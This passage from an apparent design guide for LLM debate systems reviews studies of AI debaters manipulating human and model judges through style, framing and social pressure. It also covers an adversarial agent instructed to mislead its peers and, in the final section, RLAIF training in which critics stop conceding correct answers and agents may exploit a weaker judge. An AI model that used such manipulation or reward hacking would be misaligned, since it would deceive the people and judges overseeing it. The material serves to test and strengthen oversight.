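Debates about greenways need more options than letting an agent keep its position or adopt another agent's. If one agent says "build" and another "do not build", both may do better to move to "build only with the farmer's consent". The agents also represent interests, so the designer should separate an agent's role from its recommendation. The farmer agent should speak for the farm throughout the debate, but be free to change what it recommends.

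The software should first ask each agent for its choice in a separate call, before any agent has seen another's message. This instruction then applies in every later round:

> Your current choice appears below. You may keep it or choose another option from the list. To change it, write CHANGE, the number of the claim that persuaded you, and the part of your earlier reasoning it defeats. The number of agents who hold a view is not a reason. To keep your choice, write KEEP and name the claim that counts most strongly against it.

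The last sentence adapts the prompt that limited overconfidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates. It also gives the other agents a crux to address. The instruction doesn't ask agents to reconsider, because asking would itself cause extra changes of position.

Suppose the farmer agent started with "do not build". It reads claim C5, that a fence would roughly halve dog attacks, and writes, "CHANGE to 'build only with the farmer's consent'. C5 defeats my assumption that the flock could not be protected. I would refuse consent unless the council paid for the fence." The agent has changed its recommendation for a reason about the farm, and it still represents the farmer.

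Software can check that the claim exists and has a verified quotation. To test whether the reason mattered, the designer can rerun the turn several times with C5 and its supporting argument replaced by unrelated text of similar length. If the agent still changes its choice in most runs, the stated reason probably didn't cause the change. The designer should then mark the change as unexplained and leave it out of any count of agents that the discussion persuaded.

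If a separate judge will decide the question, fixed positions are still the better default. Each agent can privately report which option it would now choose and why. The designer can then compare these reports with the judge's decision and look closely at any debate in which the judge chose an option that the agent defending it had privately given up.

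## Testing whether the rules stop manipulation

When a judge picks an answer that the debater defending it has privately abandoned, the judge may have been persuaded by a good argument or manipulated, meaning persuaded by something with no bearing on whether the answer is true.

### Manipulation and persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful form of persuasion that undermines a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction but adds that researchers disagree about where the boundary is in practice.

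A researcher can avoid some of this dispute by keeping the claims and evidence in a debate the same, changing something else, and checking whether the verdict changes. Not every change of verdict counts as manipulation. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model advocates argued legal cases before model judges. In 14 of 20 set-ups, the judges were harder to persuade when the advocates worked from the arguments in the original case, which suggests that some of the persuasion came from new arguments and not just fluent writing.

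Manipulation also shows up in different results depending on whether it targets a judge or a fellow agent. A judge usually reads the whole transcript and gives one verdict, so manipulation affects who wins. A fellow agent reads a misleading message during the discussion and may repeat it in its own words, so the next reader finds two agents making the same false claim. The damage can then be seen in how often honest agents abandon right answers.

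### What a ban on false statements leaves open

A rule against false statements would not stop all manipulation. *AVCORP* (2026) lists several forms of deception that need no false statement, such as cherry-picking, skewed framing and strategic omission. *JANUS* (2026) cites experiments with people in which the order of arguments and the precision of numbers changed how readers interpreted the same information.

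The table applies this to the greenways debate. Its last column gives the rule from earlier sections that comes closest to dealing with each kind of manipulation.

| Kind | Example | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The report found that fencing makes no difference." | Check the quotation and whether it supports the claim |
| Selection | Quoting the rise in dog attacks but not the next sentence, about fencing | Quote passages that count against the claim |
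| Emphasis, order and framing | "Half the attacks continued despite the fence," instead of "The fence halved attacks" | None |
| Style | Making a simple point about sheep at three times the necessary length | A word limit, which affects only length |
| Social pressure | "Everyone else here already accepts this." | The number of agents who hold a view is not a reason |

A ban on false statements can also have side effects. *Truth and Deception* (2026) analyses an economic model in which someone with a stake in the outcome reports to a rational reader. Raising the penalty for untrue statements reduces bias, but it also makes the reports noisier and the reader's idea of the truth less precise. Raising the penalty for deceiving the reader has the opposite effect. LLM agents may not behave like the people in this model, but a designer who bans false statements should check whether the agents'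 claims become vaguer.

### Rhetorical style and human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can sway human judges when both debaters have to stick to the facts. The study used four short detective stories with known culprits. One model debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. The judges saw only the debate.

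Each debate had six turns in three stages, with one turn per side in each stage:

1. **Scene reconstruction.** Each side presents facts that favour it, without interpreting them or accusing anyone.
2. **Arguments.** Each side accuses its suspect and explains how the evidence supports the accusation.
3. **Rebuttals.** Each side answers the other. It may reinterpret evidence but not introduce any.

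At every stage, the debaters had to avoid outside evidence and invented facts. These rules are stricter than those in most group debates.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgement. They left the scene reconstructions and the other side's turns unchanged. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen styled ones (four styles, two sides and two versions), for 68 debates in all. The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate, with a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

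| Style | Weakness it targets | Shift towards the styled side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Judging later evidence by what came first | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacy oversight | Missing faulty reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Taking technical language for expertise | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Taking length for strength of evidence | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
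| All four | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift across the four styles is statistically significant (p = .002). No single style's shift is significant, since only about 75 people judged each one, and the results don't show which style works best. The verbose version also gave an extra supporting reason, so it differed in more than style.

The 8.6 points are the difference between 50 percent and the 58.6 percent of styled debates in which judges chose the styled side. If style had no effect, judges would have chosen that side about half the time, because the researchers had divided the styles almost evenly between the two sides.

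This balance also separates the effect of style from the strength of the arguments, which would be impossible if only the side accusing the innocent suspect had used the styles. Accuracy alone would have missed the effect of style. Judges identified the culprit in about 51 percent of both the plain and the styled debates, because the styles pushed them toward the right answer about as often as away from it.

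At 51 percent accuracy, the judges were also doing little better than guessing. Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could rely on verified quotations, did far better. People may be more easily swayed by style when they have little other information, so the shift could be smaller in debates where the evidence is easier to assess.

### How far the result can be trusted

Liu and colleagues kept a styled debate only if, compared with the plain debate, it moved at least one of six model judges towards the styled side and moved none away. Otherwise, they generated the debate again. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on a model, and an ordinary attempt would probably have less effect. But a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, so the 8.6-point figure may be more relevant to that case.

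The opponent also could not object to the jargon or the fallacy, as an opponent in an ordinary debate might, because its turns were the same in the plain and styled versions.

The shift may also depend on which side uses the style. Side A always spoke first, and judges chose it in 70.8 percent of the plain debates, 66.9 percent of those in which it used a style, and 49.7 percent of those in which side B did. On these figures, style helped only the second speaker. However, only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the first figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction.

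Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But each story used only one order, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

Few judges recognised the styling. In the styled debates, 55 percent of judges reported some biased arguing, compared with 49 percent in the plain debates. Only 30 percent correctly named the styled side as the biased one. Those judges chose the styled side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing the style may have protected them, but they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it.

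The judges' written explanations suggest that looking for inconsistencies might help. Of the 8 judges who based their verdict on an inconsistency in the story or testimony, 2 chose the styled side, compared with 119 of the other 188. Eight judges are far too few for a conclusion, and all eight had read the story that judges found easiest, about a missing quarterback. Its solution depends on a contradiction: the quarterback's mother says he left his lunch at home, but it is in his locker. Judges who relied on physical evidence were often right, but 31 of 45 still chose the styled side.

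A general check on debate quality didn't catch the manipulation. Before the experiment, a model scored both sides of every debate on clarity, evidence, logic and other criteria. Each side needed at least 27 out of 30 points, and debates in which one side deliberately used fallacies still passed.

All 68 debates followed the same rules, so the study can't show whether the rules reduced manipulation. Without them, the shift might have been 20 points or the same 8.6. The result shows only that a ban on invented facts, a fixed order of stages and a ban on late evidence did not remove the shift.

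### Rules for reading a debate

The closest thing to a comparison with and without rules concerns the judge rather than the debaters. For *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 cases in which passages from the web mix safe and hazardous advice. Five agents debated each case, and a judge model then decided what to recommend. The researchers kept each case's evidence the same while varying how many agents defended the hazardous advice, their job titles and how confident they sounded.

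With DeepSeek's chat model, the judge never endorsed the hazardous advice when it saw only the evidence or when the debate was neutral. It endorsed the advice in 86 percent of cases when an agent defending it had a senior title, and in every case when three of the five agents defended it or when its defenders sounded certain. In the majority version, the judge also read more arguments for the hazardous advice, so that version does not test social pressure alone.

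Mao and colleagues then gave the judge three rules. It had to choose an answer from the evidence before reading the debate, read a version of the debate without names, titles or claims of certainty, and change its answer only for evidence it hadn't considered. Hazardous verdicts fell to 2 percent or less in the main comparison. In a separate run that removed the rules one at a time, the rate was 5 percent with all three rules and 16 percent without the first.

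These effects are large, but the test favours rules that limit the influence of the debate. The judge was already right in every case before reading the debate, so a judge that ignored it would have had a perfect score. The rules might equally stop a debate from correcting a judge that starts out wrong, so a fair test needs to include those cases too.

### An adversarial participant in a group debate

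In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent tries to mislead the others. Three agents answered a mathematics or science question independently, then revised their answers four times after reading one another's responses. They compared groups of identical models with groups in which one agent was replaced by a different model, which was either honest or instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer. An agent that deliberately misleads is a more direct threat than the conformity that occurs among honest agents.

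The main measure is the share of honest agents' answer changes in the first revision that ended in a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-70B agents on difficult mathematics, this share was 89 percent with no newcomer, 35 percent with an honest newcomer (gpt-oss-120b) and 90 percent with an adversarial one.

The first and last figures make the adversary look almost harmless because they don't account for how often agents changed their answers. Agents did so 12 percent of the time with no newcomer and 44 percent of the time with an adversarial one. As a result, changes that ended in a wrong answer, including those from one wrong answer to another, rose from 11.0 to 39.8 percent of all revisions. By the last round, the original agents' accuracy was 42 percent with no newcomer, 71 percent with an honest one and 22 percent with an adversarial one.

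GPT-4.1 was much harder to mislead. Its final accuracy was 75 percent whether there was no newcomer or an adversarial one, and 81 percent with an honest one.

The researchers also made one of the identical agents the adversary, then tested whether an honest agent running on a different model would protect the group. The table shows how often at least one honest agent was wrong at the end on questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first.

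| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary and a different honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Replacing one Llama agent with a different model, again gpt-oss-120b, seems to help in every row, but part of the improvement comes from how the researchers counted. The new agent is one of the two honest agents in the last column. It was much better at mathematics than the Llama agent it replaced, so the group might have lost fewer right answers even if the remaining Llama agent was just as easy to mislead.

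A follow-up, *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), suggests that ability matters more than variety. It compared nine combinations of models. In the six where the newcomer was the stronger model, an honest newcomer raised the others' accuracy by an average of 9.6 points after one exchange. In the three where it was weaker, the gain was 0.5 points. An adversarial newcomer increased the rate at which the others abandoned right answers by 10.2 points if it was stronger and 0.4 points if it was weaker.

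The researchers also put a weaker honest newcomer in a group that already had an adversary. The remaining honest agent gained 5.0 points after the first exchange, but by the last round it was 3.0 points worse off than in a group of identical honest agents. The 3.0-point difference could be due to chance, and the researchers ran this test only once. The result does not support the idea that a different model protects a group just by being different.

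Designers can't treat a mix of strong and weak agents as a safeguard, because the strongest agent is the most able both to correct the others and to mislead them. Two Qwen-7B agents grouped with an honest gpt-oss-120b had a final accuracy 21.4 points higher than a group of three Qwen-7B agents. When gpt-oss-120b was told to mislead them, their accuracy ended 6.2 points below that group's.

Rules about style might do little against this kind of adversary if a bare wrong answer misleads the group about as well as a false derivation. In the first study, Nilayam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 agents four versions of the adversary's message, from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. Honest agents gave up a right answer on 7.5, 5.4, 5.8 and 10.0 percent of questions, with no clear trend. With only 100 questions per version, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

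### A test with rules on and off

Zargari Marandi argues that researchers should treat the debate protocol as an explicit experimental variable. Liu and colleagues and Nilayam and colleagues all held it fixed, so the effect of rules on manipulation by debaters is still unknown. A direct test would have the same debaters attempt the same manipulation with and without the rules:

1. Prepare a large set of questions, each with its own documents and two opposing answers.
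2. Run debates on every question with no rules and with the rules under test. Use the same models, documents and word limit in both groups, so that length can't explain the result.
3. In half the debates in each group, tell the first side to use one of Liu and colleagues' styles. In the other half, tell the second side to do so. Let the opponent read each styled message and answer it.
4. Show every debate in both speaking orders, but to different judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has both debaters write at the same time, which makes it easy to swap their messages.
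5. Ask each judge to read one debate and choose a side, then compare how often judges choose the styled side in the two groups.

The test measures the share of judges who choose the styled side, so it works even for questions without a right answer, such as whether to build a greenway. It should also include some factual questions, and plain debates in both groups, because a rule could reduce manipulation and still make judges less accurate.

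Screening the debates can bias the comparison. Suppose researchers keep debates without rules only if they moved a model judge, then write versions with rules for the same questions. Only the debates without rules would have been selected for successful manipulation, so the rules would look effective even if they did nothing. The simplest solution is to keep every debate.

People who don't know the purpose of the test should also label the styles in the messages. If the rules work, these labels would show whether the debaters stopped using the style or still used it but it no longer had an effect.

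The number of judges needed in each group is roughly:

judges = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of judges who choose the styled side without the rules, and p₂ is the share who choose it with them. The constant 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. The table uses Liu and colleagues' 58.6 percent for p₁ and adds a row in case screening inflated that figure.

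| Share without rules | Share with rules | Judges per group |
|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 50% (manipulation removed) | about 520 |
| 58.6% | 54.3% (manipulation halved) | about 2,080 |
| 55% | 50% (manipulation removed) | about 1,560 |

At the rates Liu and colleagues paid, the first test would cost about $5,000 for both groups and the second about $20,000, excluding the recruitment platform's fees. The second test is the more realistic target because few rules are likely to remove an effect completely.

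These figures assume that judgements are independent, but judges who read about the same question are likely to react in similar ways, so the design effect from the comparison of templates applies here too. With a correlation of 0.10, five judges per question in each group would raise the first figure from 520 to about 730, and twenty would raise it to about 1,500. Writing a hundred questions is therefore better than recruiting more people to judge four stories.

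Model judges could run the same test cheaply as a pilot, but only people can show whether the rules protect people.

Testing for manipulation among agents requires questions whose answers are in the documents, such as whether fencing reduced dog attacks. One agent defends a false answer, and the designer counts how often the honest agents abandon a correct one. The agents could follow the claim-ground-stance format from *The Consistency Illusion*, which already limits when they may change their answers.

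This test needs four conditions: groups with and without an adversary, each with and without the rules. Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers without seeing anyone else's, and Nilayam and colleagues' Llama agents went from right to wrong answers on 13.6 percent of questions with no adversary present. A rule that discouraged all answer changes would look like a defence against manipulation unless the designer also measured its effect in groups without an adversary.

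The adversary raised the Llama agents' losses from 13.6 to 30.8 percent. Detecting an effect of the rules would take about 150 questions per condition if they removed that increase, and about 660 if they halved it. The honest agents must answer all of these questions correctly at first, so the designer will have to write more than that number. The same runs should include questions that the honest agents get wrong at first, to check that the rules still let an honest agent correct the other agents.

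## Choosing and instructing the judge

Debate rules that improve one judge's verdicts can have no effect on another's, or make them worse. Liu and colleagues showed that rhetorical style sways some judges, but a judge can also fail when nobody is trying to manipulate it. The debaters may have no information to add to what it already has, or it may repeat their claims instead of checking them.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

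Debate has done best when the debaters have read a source that the judge has not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate with judges that saw the same material as the debaters but were less capable. The debaters ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and argued about 128 questions from each of nine datasets on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and four models acted as judges.

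Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but a more demanding comparison is with a judge that answers alone. On text questions with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro did about equally well either way.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

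A judge may therefore be too weak to make use of a debate, or strong enough to judge well without one. Four models, all now outdated, are too few to show where these limits are.

Most attempts to help the judges made little difference. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and giving judges worked examples brought no significant gain. Telling judges to reason step by step either changed nothing or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who reason for themselves ignore better reasoning from the debaters, but they did not test this.

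They also tested agents that chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. A designer should therefore count false acceptances and false rejections separately, because debate may be worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, even if overall accuracy barely changes.

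### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues studied which judges benefit from a critic. A proposer agent writes a solution and argues for it. A critic running on the same model then says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids.

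The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score for recognising correct solutions and the F1 score for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table shows the gain from adding the critic and two possible explanations for it. "Judge alone" means the judge saw the solution but no arguments. The checking rates are the share of correct verdicts for which the judge did some work of its own, such as running through the program with a test input.

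| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge alone wrong | Critic wrong | Judge checks, without → with critic | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 21.7% | 10.7% | 99% → 98% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 24.2% | 9.1% | 88% → 91% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 37.0% | 21.9% | 100% → 100% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 16.7% | 20.3% | 82% → 31% | +1.4 |
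| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.7% | 67% → 53% | −0.2 |

Debate helped only in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge and the judge kept checking for itself. The debater was better than the judge at solving the tasks in all five pairings, so a stronger debater was not enough.

One programming problem gives a number of nodes and a target, and asks for a tree whose subtree sizes add up to that target. A judge without a critic went through the examples in the problem and accepted a faulty program. With a critic, the judge rejected it. The critic pointed out that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1, but the program accepted any target from n upwards. The judge then tried a tree with three nodes and found that its total was at least 5.

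In another problem, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified this input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also held or failed together every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether one matters more than the other, or whether both reflect how capable the models are. The checking rates are less certain than the error rates because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, in some cases only a sample of them, and no person verified its labels.

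In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so accepting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. A judge is therefore most useful when the critic might be dishonest, but Elasky and colleagues did not include critics instructed to mislead.

### One critique or a full debate

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The table shows the errors and the cost per task for three of the pairings, excluding the cost of writing the original solution.

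| Debaters / judge | Judge alone | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 21.7% wrong, $0.016 | 11.3% wrong, $0.021 | 12.1% wrong, $0.059 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 37.0% wrong, $0.43 | 20.0% wrong, $0.76 | 19.3% wrong, $1.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 16.7% wrong, $0.001 | 18.0% wrong, $0.002 | 16.9% wrong, $0.003 |

For every 100 puzzles, a single critique with the Opus models cost $33 more and prevented 17 errors, which is about $2 per error prevented. Continuing to a full debate cost another $79 and prevented less than one additional error. With the larger Qwen pairing, a critique cost about 5 cents per error prevented. With gpt-oss, a critique cost slightly more and prevented no errors.

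A stronger judge can replace much of the debate. When the researchers gave the larger Qwen debaters a judge of the same size, the judge's score when working alone rose from 66 to 80, while its score after one critique stayed at 85. The gain from a full debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Designers can use this option only if they have a stronger judge and trust it.

### What to tell the judge

The judge's instructions also affected the measured gain from debate. The original prompt told judges to trace the program themselves, to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a specific failing input before rejecting a solution. Removing these and similar instructions raised the smaller Qwen judge's score without a critic from 69 to 77, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. About half of the original gain therefore arose because the original prompt lowered the judge's score without a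 critic.

One reason may be that a judge told to find faults sometimes invents them. In one debate, both agents correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the previous line of the program prevented. Still, a designer can't assume that a prompt tuned for one judge will suit another. The shorter prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores by 2 to 7 points, partly because this judge more often failed to give its verdict in a readable format.

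Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare the proposer's account with the critic's and to name the check that would best distinguish them. They also recommend letting critics agree, and letting judges conclude that neither side has supported its case. They have not tested these instructions. A version for factual disputes in the greenways debate might read:

> Find the claim the agents disagree on. Say what each agent thinks the source shows. Name one check that would show who is right. Carry it out using the source and quote the words that settle it. If the source does not settle it, write "not settled". If the check finds no fault, do not look for one.

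This instruction gives the judge a specific task, unlike a general request to think step by step. A reviewer can check whether the judge did it.

### What human judges already believe

People have opinions before they read a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports 507 human judgements from five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. In the main experiment, each person chose between two opposing statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

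Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to keep to one line of reasoning. For example, an agent defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise argue the same position in different words. They did not test debates without the rule.

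Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a consultancy. The rise is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the confidence interval around 57.6 percent runs from about 47 to 68, and the 9-point difference in final accuracy between the groups could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

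Model judges read the same kind of debate. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers did not assign them any beliefs.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. The researchers also told some models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. The results were again mixed and are hard to interpret because the prompt told judges both to respond based on that belief and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

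Rahman and colleagues grouped their human judges by their beliefs before the debates about COVID-19. Among judges who accepted the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent with debate but fell from 63.4 to about 56 percent with a consultant. Sceptical judges improved from 62.0 to 69.0 percent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent with a consultant. An opponent therefore mattered more for judges who accepted the consensus. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies but only 8.6 percent of debates, so people with a sound general view of a subject can still be easy to mislead about a particular claim.

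The judges' confidence was less impressive. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was slightly more informative than a constant 50 percent after debates and considerably less informative after consultancies.

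Giving a model judge human profiles can make it more accurate without making it a better stand-in for people. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their participants, its accuracy after debates was 77 to 79 percent, compared with 69.8 percent without a profile. But it gave the same verdict as the participant it was imitating in only 66.1 percent of cases, slightly less often than without the profile. Researchers therefore can't use such a judge to learn how human judges would respond to a rule.

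### When accepting every answer works just as well

Judges may also trust an AI system too much because it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* tested this in two studies, using questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people questioned a model about four problems each. Their accuracy was 71 percent, significantly below the 75 percent they would have achieved by accepting the model's answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

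The second study gave people more time. Its 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. Freelancers were right 73 percent of the time with the suggestions and 74 percent without, while the model's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

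More effort and a list of checks therefore did not make these people useful supervisors. A designer should always compare a judge with a baseline that accepts every answer. Where possible, the judge should also form a view before learning which answer the system prefers.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges can correct individual mistakes, provided the judges don't all make the same ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared voting with discussion. The researchers combined people's individual verdicts by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence. Group accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent with majority voting and from 45.8 to 65.3 percent with weighted voting (p = 0.028 for each).

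Much of this gain came from the debate. After reading it, the people in the combined data were individually right about 61 percent of the time. Weighted voting added about 4 points to that, and simple voting added about 1. Group discussion didn't help in a separate comparison, where people's accuracy was 63.0 percent after a debate and 62.2 percent after they had also discussed it.

A designer could also use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to another reviewer. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 improved accuracy by only one percentage point and kept just 28 percent of the verdicts.

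Model judges often switched to the majority's answer during discussion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges switched to the majority's answer 53.8 percent of the time, and group accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

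The next table shows how often a judge in the minority gave up the right answer or adopted it. In mixed panels, the judges ran on different models and had different personas.

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

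In panels of identical models, wrong majorities seemed more persuasive than right ones, but the difference was not significant in an analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence (p = 0.22). Some judges may also have kept false beliefs because the prompt assigned them, not because the arguments were better. The evidence for mixing is stronger in panels of seven, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. But the researchers changed the models and personas together, so either could explain the improvement.

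Expanding panels from three judges to seven brought no significant gain under any method. A sensible starting point is to have three different models judge independently and combine their verdicts by vote, although the researchers did not test voting with mixed panels. Judges should record their votes before any discussion, and the designer should keep the results from both before and after it.

### Testing a judge before using it

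For the greenways debate, the designer can score a judge on the same factual questions that test the rules, such as whether fencing reduced dog attacks. About 200 questions would be enough to detect a drop in errors as large as the one in the bigger Qwen pairing. Roughly half of the proposed answers should be wrong so that false acceptances are easy to measure.

1. **Measure the judge alone.** Show it the question, the source and the proposed answer, without any arguments. Record false acceptances and false rejections, and compare the result with accepting every answer.
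2. **Measure the critic alone.** Ask it whether each answer is correct and score it in the same way. If it makes as many mistakes as the judge, try a better critic before building a debate.
3. **Test whether the judge checks.** Show it the critiques and read a sample of its explanations, including those for correct verdicts. Then change some critiques so that they cite a fault that isn't there, and count how often the judge notices. If it mostly repeats the critic, change the instructions or the judge and repeat the test.
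4. **Compare one critique with a full debate.** Use the same questions for both. Add rebuttals only if they prevent enough further errors to justify their cost.

The third step adds false critiques to the method Elasky and colleagues used. These critiques test whether the judge provides the protection it is supposed to, because a judge that accepts a false objection in this test would probably also accept one from a dishonest critic.

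The designer can then work out what each prevented error costs:

cost per error prevented = extra cost per question ÷ fall in the error rate

This came to about $2 for the Opus critiques. For human judges, the calculation should also include their reading time, which will usually cost more than the model calls. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* earned $17.50 per question, and Rahman and colleagues' judges spent about 11 minutes on each debate or consultancy.

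These tests cover only factual questions, so the designer can limit the judge's role to settling disputes about the documents and leave the final choice to the people accountable for it. The results also apply only to the models tested. A stronger judge may no longer need the critic, and a new critic may make mistakes that the judge was not tested on, so replacing either one means running the tests again.

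## Training agents under debate rules

A rule that works on prompted agents may fail once a developer trains them to win. In reinforcement learning, software gives each message a model writes a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring messages more likely. If the reward comes from a judge's verdict, training favours whatever the judge accepts, including both sound arguments and tricks the judge falls for. A trained agent can therefore come to use regularly a trick that a prompted agent would use only by chance.

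In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues found that an honesty rule lost its effect during training. One prompt told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. Another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was correct. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when both prompts led to the same behaviour.

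Training can also undo the effect of a bad instruction. When the researchers told the problem-solving agent to give wrong answers and deceive the judge, it learned to ignore the instruction, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Agents seem to keep following an instruction only if doing so earns reward.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

The experiment used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model acts as the judge. The agents ran on a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and worked on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 percent of the held-out test problems. The agents' model started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

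One model played both the solver and its critic, and could reason privately before each message. The judge voted eight times on the final answer. The solver's reward was r, its share of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it scores 0.75 and the critic scores 0.25. Each vote the critic wins adds 0.125 to its score, whether or not the solution is correct. A critic that confirms a correct solution will probably lose all eight votes and score nothing, which explains why the honesty rule didn't last.

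For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one solver without a critic and another whose reward was based on the true answers instead of a judge's votes. When the judge's votes set the solver's reward, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

### Detecting judge exploitation

A rising reward doesn't show whether a solver is getting better at mathematics or at fooling the judge. The researchers therefore compared the judge's verdicts with the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

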